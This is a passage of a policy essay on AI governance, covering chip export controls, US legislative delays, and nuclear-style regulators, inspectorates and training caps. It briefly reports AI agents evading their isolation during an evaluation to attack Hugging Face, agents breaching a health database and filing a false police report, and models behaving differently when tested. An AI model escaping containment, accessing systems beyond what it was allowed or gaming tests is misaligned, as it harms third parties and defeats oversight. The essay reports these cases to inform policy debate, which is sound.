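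China's own production of AI chips has been small. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. The United States now has more than five million dedicated AI processors. Kessler had an incentive to describe the controls as effective, but China would be far behind even if Huawei made several times as many chips as he said.

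However, the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one in March 2026, by Stanford HAI's measure. This is weaker evidence that the controls have failed than it seems, because even a severe chip shortage could produce a modest gap in test scores. If algorithms improve at the rate of Epoch AI's middle estimate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute falls only a year behind. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad and train on the output of American models. A shortage would have a larger effect on how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, which test scores don't measure.

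The controls may also have made China more self-sufficient. They gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and Beijing a reason to turn down the H200 when Washington offered it. Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop he was sceptical of "grand visions for what export restrictions can do", and pointed out that China built an atomic bomb, a thermonuclear bomb and a satellite in spite of Western export controls.

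Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to Nvidia's chips, and the rules have changed too often for their effects to be measured clearly. DeepSeek's H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them, so its success with V3 is better evidence about the loophole in the 2022 rules than about the tighter rules that followed. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by months at the frontier and had a larger effect on the scale at which they can offer their models.

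## Why have legislatures been slow to impose binding controls on AI?

In 2018 Congress gave the Commerce Department broad power over exports, which officials later applied to AI chips. It has given no agency comparable power over how American companies develop AI models. Despite years of bipartisan effort, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

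Observers attribute legislatures' slowness to the lack of a disaster, disagreement among experts, AI's many peaceful uses, fear of China, company lobbying and gaps in American law. Several of these could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about when and where governments will act, so they can be partly tested against the record of the past few years.

### Nothing comparable to Hiroshima

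President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. No AI accident has killed people on a comparable scale. The best-known failure so far, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, hurt nobody.

Disasters have also pushed Congress to control private industries. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In autumn 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine without testing whether it was poisonous, and it killed more than 100 people. The deaths overcame the resistance to stronger regulation, and Congress passed a new law the following June. Drug makers have since had to give the government evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. Several AI bills are now stalled in a similar way.

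Even after Hiroshima, only domestic controls came quickly.

| Event | Control that followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | US Atomic Energy Act signed, August 1946 | 1 year |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 | 24½ years |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol adopted, 1997 | 6 years |
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | China's rules for public AI services in force, August 2023 | Under 9 months |
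| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU AI Act in force, August 2024 | 20 months |
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | California's SB 53 signed, September 2025 | 34 months |
| Announcement of Mythos, April 2026 | Trump's order on testing frontier models, June 2026 | 8 weeks |

By this measure China and the EU were quick, though the European Commission had proposed the EU's law in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Congress looks slow because it still hasn't passed a frontier AI law four years after that release. Legislating on nuclear materials in 1946 was easier for Congress because the government already owned the plants and the plutonium.

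### Disputed dangers and obvious benefits

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a legislator can find a distinguished scientist to support either side. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10% or more. No regulator would license a nuclear reactor with those odds of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while LeCun opposed it.

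In 1946 physicists argued about who should control atomic energy, but nobody doubted that the bomb worked. AI hacking reached a similar point in 2026. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) recalls telling someone from the national security world about nearly a decade of work on AI policy. The person laughed and replied, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Experts were still arguing about extinction when officials responded to a specific ability that Anthropic had demonstrated. This suggests that a demonstration can prompt a government to respond without a consensus among experts.

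AI's usefulness explains less of the delay. Plutonium had no civilian customers in 1946, while AI products have hundreds of millions of users, so a badly drafted rule could annoy a large share of voters. But medicines and airliners also have many users, and governments approve both before sale. Most current proposals concern only a handful of developers. Widespread use is a much stronger argument against strict rules for every AI product than for exempting the few most powerful models.

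### California's veto

SB 1047 would have gone further than any law that California, New York or Illinois has passed since. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to switch off models they directly controlled and to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

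OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He said it could therefore miss small but dangerous models and give the public "a false sense of security", while applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of large ones. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

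A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the objection to rules based on size cannot fully explain the veto. The two bills differ more in what they require. SB 53 makes developers publish their safety plans but, unlike the vetoed bill, does not forbid risky releases or require an off-switch. Newsom may have changed his mind about size, since the expert report he commissioned after the veto accepted compute as one measure among several. Still, the sequence suggests that company opposition, and the state's wish to keep those companies, affected how strict California's law was more than whether the state passed one.

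### The fight over state laws

Companies did worse in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had put the moratorium in the bill, but even he voted to remove it. Under the moratorium, states that kept enforcing their AI laws would have risked losing money from a $42 billion broadband programme. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the committee's senior Democrat, counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

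Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who helped lead the revolt, told MeriTalk that the moratorium could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her complaint had little to do with catastrophic risk, and the vote imposed no controls on AI. The vote is good evidence that the industry cannot get whatever it wants from Congress, but it does little to show that Congress was ready to regulate frontier models itself.

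Congress again failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws that November, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it set up a process for identifying burdensome state AI laws, challenging them in court and restricting funds for states that keep them. Another firm, Moore & Van Allen, notes exceptions for child safety and for the states' own use of AI. The technology industry had lobbied for such limits, according to TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections* (2025).

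An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois both enacted their frontier AI laws after Trump signed this one.

### What election money bought

AI investors and executives also tried to influence who sits in Congress by funding super PACs, campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, advocates light regulation and a single set of national rules. The Next Web's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

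Leading the Future and Public First had their largest fight in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for the House of Representatives. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Using federal records, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, put the total for that race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. The networks mostly avoided close contests after that, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent the most in such a race on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost despite its $4.8 million in support.

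AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, which is less than Anthropic earned on an average day in the first half of 2026. The industry could afford far more. The money could have had an effect even though the groups lost races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came from members' fear of its super PACs. That fear can discourage a member from backing a bill before anyone votes. AI groups probably pose less of a threat since the election, and Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

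Voters favor regulating AI but seldom rank it as their top issue. In a 2025 Pew survey, 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried that it would go too far. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. Yet AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign, according to Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

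Public anger, where it appeared, was mostly about data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the election, a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs. Members were responding to AI's effect on household electricity bills.

### Fear of falling behind China

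In his order on state laws, Trump promised a "minimally burdensome" national policy to protect American dominance in AI. Officials who believe the United States is racing China have a reason to reject rules that would slow only American companies.

But rivalry between countries has led to stricter controls as well as looser ones. Fear of other countries motivated both the atomic secrecy rules of 1946 and the opening of nuclear power to companies in 1954. The administration's export controls of June 2026 took Anthropic's best models off the market, which did not help the United States compete. Competition does not make reviews before release impossible either, since China requires them for public AI services even though its developers are behind.

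### Weak agencies and free speech

No federal agency has clear authority to license AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests them by agreement, with a budget of $15 million. Axios cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI action plan. Fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. In 2024, the Supreme Court also made it harder for agencies to regulate AI under existing laws when it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

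Officials have relied on export law and voluntary agreements because of these gaps. But that does not explain why Congress has left the gaps open, even though in 1946 it created an agency with sweeping powers over atomic energy.

Free-speech law would limit Congress even if it wanted to regulate AI. Some courts already treat source code as speech, and companies are claiming protection for what their programs produce. Tech Policy Press (2025) reports that RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, sued New York in 2025 over a law against using AI to coordinate rents and argued that its pricing recommendations are protected speech. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law on disclosing training data, and trade secrets were a central argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

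Neither case concerns catastrophic risk, where courts may be more willing to accept limits on speech. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules to bar *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A law requiring safety tests would restrict speech much less directly than that ban did, so the First Amendment is a better reason to draft such a law carefully than to avoid passing one.

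### The Senate talks of September 2026

The Senate came closest to a binding law just before the midterm elections. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone within the decade, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week.

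The draft would have created a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against causing harm. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described the main terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks.

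John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated with Cruz and with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They disagreed about how far the bill should go, and above all about who should run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

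Congress also had little time, since the House planned to sit for only one week before the election and the Senate for three. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on the subject before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the next recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

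Many people who wanted strict controls objected to the override of state laws. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other groups, from the progressive Demand Progress Action to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for compulsory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government instead of by AI companies. They also told Congress not to give up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. But many companies want a single national rule more than anything else from Congress, so a bill without the override would offer them little.

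Industry opposition alone cannot explain the failure, because the heads of several leading developers were calling for a slowdown that same week. Congress is also slow to regulate technology of any kind. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, told Axios that other countries had passed privacy rules, updated antitrust law and required more transparency, while in the United States "we didn't do any of it."

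Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a strict bill would still have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach the president.

### Asking the courts instead

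On 12 November Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups rely on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property, so the groups say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

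The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its case from the companies' own words. It quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. It also lists incidents in which AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The warnings and incidents are embarrassing for the defendants, but a judge would have to interpret a consumer-protection law very broadly to halt a whole line of research.

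An antitrust suit filed in September makes the opposite accusation against some of the same companies. It claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow down, at the expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Without a statute, developers risk being sued both for continuing and for agreeing to hold back.

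### Brussels, Beijing and Washington

The EU regulated private developers without waiting for a catastrophe. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried unsuccessfully to replace binding duties for general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly to protect two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Private ownership can therefore give a government a reason to protect its own companies, but it does not prevent legislation. Most of the cost of the EU's rules falls on American developers, who have no voters in Europe. In 2024 California's governor, by contrast, had to decide whether to regulate developers based in his own state.

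China's AI developers are also companies, but they have had to register public AI services since 2023. They can't fund an opposition candidate or count on an independent court to strike down a rule. This suggests that private owners can obstruct controls only where the political system gives them the means. China's case also shows that a state powerful enough to impose controls may not address every danger, because the Communist Party used its control mainly to police political content, the danger that worried it most.

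The United States is the most revealing case because its policy changed while Anthropic remained a private company. In March 2026, the administration was dismissing the risks of AI. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models after officials changed their view of what those models could do. Even then, they used executive action, which doesn't require a majority in Congress.

Ownership did affect the form of control. To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic promised to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Rinehart quotes. A state laboratory would have received orders, whereas Anthropic had to accept terms that no legislature had written. Rinehart says the Commerce Department "strong-armed" the company into them.

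## Would a nuclear-style regulator or inspectorate work for AI?

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asked governments to replace such improvised agreements with law. It called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate about banning the most dangerous capabilities. Other proposals copy nuclear institutions more directly.

| Design | Nuclear model | Functions it copies | Whose agreement it needs |
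|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulator | The NRC | Defining the hazard, permission, inspection, punishment | Congress, and the president unless Congress overrides a veto |
| International inspectorate | The IAEA | Counting and inspection | The countries that make chips and those that train frontier models |
| Treaty cap on training | Limits on weapons tests | Permission (refused above a set size), counting, inspection | The United States and China, at least |
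| Public ownership | The AEC's monopoly of 1946 | Permission and guarding, through ownership | Congress, which would also have to pay the owners |

### Federal examiners inside companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from November 2026, follows the nuclear model closely. It proposes that the Energy Department's laboratories, the standards agency NIST, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies write a common scale of AI hazards within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and buildings, to check that each company's safeguards matched the hazard level.

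The proposed scale borrows from two existing ones. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into three categories by how far the harm from an accident could reach, which it can estimate from the type and quantity of radioactive material. Biosafety levels, from 1 to 4, depend on experts' judgement of how infectious and deadly a microbe is and what a laboratory does with it. An AI scale would have to resemble the biosafety levels, because nobody can estimate a model's danger from a physical quantity. Anthropic also modelled its own 2023 policy on the biosafety levels. The main difference between that policy and the proposed scale is that a company could not rewrite the government's scale when a rival pulled ahead.

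The framework does not say that an examiner who finds a problem could stop a training run or a release, and it mentions penalties only in its section on military and intelligence AI. A developer with no defence work might therefore face no new penalty for hiding a danger. The three bills already before Congress would create the power to block a model.

Even a regulator with the power to shut down a plant may not use it. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year, because they suspected cracks in its lid. The owner objected, and the NRC, which had inspectors stationed at the plant throughout, let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's finances had strongly influenced the delay.

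### The votes and the money

Senator Maria Cantwell, whose party will control the Senate from January, published six principles for AI legislation in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Londono replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal law would help only if it overrode state laws, the issue that divided senators in September.

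*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and took at least 259 House seats. If every Democrat backed a bill, they would still need four Republican senators to bring it to a vote. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed that Congress first reorganize itself by creating a joint committee of both chambers with full power to write AI laws and oversee the industry, "just as we did with nuclear energy in the 1940s" (Slotkin, 2026). Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, with nine members from each chamber and an unusual power to draft bills. This let a small group of legislators become experts, but also let them grow close to the industry. Congress abolished the committee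 in 1977 after critics accused it of protecting nuclear power.

A similar conflict could arise in the executive branch. All three pending bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act, which some writers recommend as a template for AI, also gave promotion and regulation to one agency, and Congress separated the two roles twenty years later because they conflicted. An independent commission would fit the later nuclear model better, though the NRC's independence has proved fragile.

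Funding a nuclear-style AI regulator would be easier than hiring specialists for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends about $950 million a year, more than 60 times the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and recovers nearly all of it through fees on the companies it regulates. If five frontier developers split that amount equally, each would pay about $190 million, or about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026.

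### Can anyone measure a model's danger?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, argued in a 2023 essay for *Time* that companies comparing AI to nuclear weapons should accept nuclear standards of proof. A reactor's owner must demonstrate that the reactor is safe before running it. Engineers first define what a system is for and the conditions it must operate in. They then list the ways it could fail, trace how several small failures could combine, and add barriers that do not all depend on the same part. The result is a "safety case", a structured argument that a regulator can check.

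In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests requiring such a case before each frontier training run, and eventually a regulator's approval. In September, senators considered a weaker measure that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

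The trouble is how much proof nuclear standards demand. The NRC's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core is one accident in 10,000 years of operation. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a model caused a disaster in fewer than one in 10,000 uses of some kind. If testers relied on trials alone and saw no failures, they would need

number of trials ≈ 3 ÷ failure rate = 3 × 10,000 = 30,000.

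Computers can run 30,000 trials cheaply, but the result holds only if the trials resemble real use, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Nuclear engineers calculate a reactor's risk from the known failure rates of its pumps, valves and power supplies, without having to run it for 30,000 years. A neural network has no comparable parts, and researchers cannot yet say what most of its weights do. A safety case for AI would therefore have to rest mainly on the barriers around the model, such as isolation from the internet, monitoring and human approval, which engineers can analyse by ordinary methods.

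OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation, with their safeguards reduced so that staff could see what they were capable of. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them. An inspectorate that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would run the same risk, so it would need its own secure facilities or strict rules for the companies' facilities.

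Regulation is possible without a good measure of risk. American officials licensed reactors for about two decades before the first full estimate of accident probabilities appeared in 1975. During that time, they assumed a very bad accident and required strong containment and distance from cities. An AI regulator could likewise assume that a new model was dangerous until tests suggested otherwise, and require isolation in proportion to the assumed danger. But officials in the 1950s knew how much radioactive material a reactor held, which set an upper limit on what could escape. An AI regulator would have to guess both the size of an accident and its probability.

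A regulator who applied Khlaaf's approach literally would also have to refuse general-purpose models or make companies license each use separately, because safety engineers judge a system for a defined use and these models have none. Licensing each use might suit a model that controls a power grid, but it would do little about a model that a laboratory uses internally to build its successor, unless the regulator counted research as a use.

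### Costs and delays

Critics of nuclear regulation offer a warning about copying it for AI. The United States has built very few reactors since the 1980s, and two recent ones in Georgia cost more than twice their original budget. At a House hearing in June 2026, members of both parties sponsored bills to simplify licensing hearings and speed up approval of fuel recycling (Hill Heat (2026)). Jeremy Harrell testified there for ClearPath Action, which campaigns for such reforms (Harrell (2026), *Testimony of Jeremy Harrell*).

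Regulation explains only part of the expense of building reactors. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues studied five decades of American reactor costs and found that "soft" factors, such as supervising labour, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that increase. South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet it built them at falling cost for decades by repeating a few designs.

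Delay can still kill people, and regulators seldom get the blame. When Germany closed its reactors, utilities burned more coal and gas. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. A regulator that delayed an AI model able to speed up medical research could do similar harm that nobody would count.

The argument is weaker against a regime that covers only a handful of developers, because everyone else could keep using approved models. A hospital waiting for a new model still has last year's, whereas a reactor that never opens produces no electricity. The benefit lost by waiting depends on how much better the new model is, which also roughly determines how dangerous it might be.

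### An IAEA for AI

National regulators cannot stop a race between countries. Belfield proposes harmonizing them through an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would share the technology's benefits and inspect for misuse. The agency would begin by testing models with the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded. It would then develop common safeguards, monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres.

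The inspectors Belfield proposes could look for undeclared training by sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that a chip was doing work its owner had not reported, without revealing what the work was. Belfield also wants rules for guarding model weights. RAND researchers have already defined five levels of security for this, which officials could use as one part of an AI hazard scale. The third level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached it.

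Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would use access to chips as a reward, allowing only countries with an agency-certified regulator to import the most advanced ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting safeguards. A government could also deny large concentrations of chips to domestic companies that refused oversight.

Access to chips works best as a reward for countries that matter least to frontier AI. A threat to withhold Nvidia's chips has little force against the United States, where Nvidia designs them. China is short of chips and might gain a lot, but its government discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200 when the US government offered it. Chinese officials would see an agreement that made their laboratories depend on American permission as similar to the export controls they are trying to escape.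 Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and concedes that the case becomes much weaker if better algorithms or decentralized training change this.

#### A club of leading states

India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let only five countries keep their nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that gave a few countries similar privileges would draw the same complaint from countries that had no part in writing the rules but whose people would also live with the results.

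An AI inspectorate that exempted the leading powers would be useless as well as unfair, because the most dangerous AI training takes place in the United States and China. The IAEA can do much of its work without auditing the American stockpile because its main task is to stop more countries from getting the bomb. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries most able to refuse inspection, which the IAEA has never managed to do.

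Belfield responds to the complaint about fairness by pointing to the agency's promise to share research and access. Poorer countries valued similar help from the IAEA. But a radiotherapy machine does not help its recipient build a bomb, whereas access to a very capable model may be what the inspectors are trying to limit.

#### Trade secrets

An inspector who can examine a model may also learn how a company made it. Companies have good reason to worry about this, since a competitor could save months of work by learning a training method. The US government also would not want Chinese inspectors reading American code.

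Nuclear inspectors have also had to check plants without learning their secrets. Centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and would help a country make a bomb. In the early 1980s six countries agreed with the IAEA and Euratom, Europe's nuclear inspectorate, that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year and along agreed routes. This let them check, without studying the machines, that nobody had altered the plant to make weapons material. Countries may also reject individual inspectors. The best-known thief of centrifuge designs, Abdul Qadeer Khan, was not an inspector but a former employee of a Dutch subcontractor, who took the designs to Pakistan in the 1970s.

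The compromise would only partly work for AI. An inspector can see from the aisle if a centrifuge plant's pipes have been changed, but a tester has to use an AI model to find a dangerous ability, and sometimes needs its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how much assurance they provide, from a short review of one system to continuous checks designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive. Rivals in an arms race would want the top grade, which requires the most access to secrets. Secrets are easier to protect in public reports. A June draft from Rep. Trahan's office would let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish while licensed auditors checked their safety frameworks.

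### A cap on training

Researchers at MIRI would go further and stop frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Barnett and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal if the developer declared them and accepted monitoring. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a registered facility.

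The thresholds are consistent with one another. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second. They would take about five years to reach the banned size and 18 days to reach the monitored one. DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computation as the cap allows, and the largest run Epoch AI has listed took 500 times the cap. People could still use existing models.

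The nearest nuclear precedent for a cap on AI training is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismographs abroad could detect large tests but measured their force imprecisely, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after each side had let the other bring instruments to its test site. Seismographs cannot detect AI training, so a cap would depend on tracking chips from the beginning.

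A regulator that capped computing power would also have to restrict progress in algorithms. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, an ability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the cap in about two years and eight months. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to prohibit research that would make superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. This would revive the most intrusive part of the 1946 Act, its control of knowledge. The Act's secrecy covered a field that the government had largely created at restricted sites, whereas AI researchers publish openly, work in many countries and could test a new idea on a few chips.

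A cap could fail because a party cheated or changed its mind. Its supporters answer that even an imperfect cap would gain time, and that both powers would enforce it out of self-interest if they believed superintelligence could kill everyone. That belief is missing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* comments on a smaller step, the senators' bill to make the Energy Department plan a permanent system of oversight. It recommends that the plan explain how the United States could gain assurance that superintelligence was "being appropriately prevented or managed beyond its borders". Domestic inspection matters here because a country that can't inspect its own laboratories would have little to offer when negotiating over those in other countries.

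### Talks between the powers and at the United Nations

The United States and China have no agreement that limits the training of AI models or allows inspections of either country's laboratories. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is valuable, but it was easy to make because neither country wanted to hand over that decision, and it includes no means of verification.

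Pressure for something larger grew in 2026, much of it from AI companies and their employees. OpenAI has endorsed government action to encourage international collaboration and promised detailed proposals. Some politicians want both to slow AI and to contain China. Slotkin called on 7 December for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and on chip sales to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). These aims may be compatible, since Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the negotiation of the first arms treaties, but chips are also the best thing Washington has to offer China in negotiations.

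In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can inspect a laboratory or bind a government. The panel assesses evidence without recommending policies, and both bodies exclude military AI. The Dialogue's first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States opposed. China has promoted a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which emphasizes development and access for poorer countries.

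The IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but by then both superpowers wanted such a body, unlike in 1946.

### Public ownership or a power to pause

If companies race because investors expect growth, a government could remove that pressure by taking over the companies. LegisTrack, a bill-tracking site, notes that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill mentions nationalization as a possible response to an imminent or existential threat. The bill does not order it. It would create a testing programme within 90 days and require a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Belfield suggests a milder version, in which the United States and its allies run frontier training jointly with companies at a few very secure sites.

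One reason for Belfield's project was that training runs seemed likely to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. That reason has weakened because the companies have found the money. Security and legitimacy are better reasons, since governments know how to guard secrets from foreign spies and can be removed by voters.

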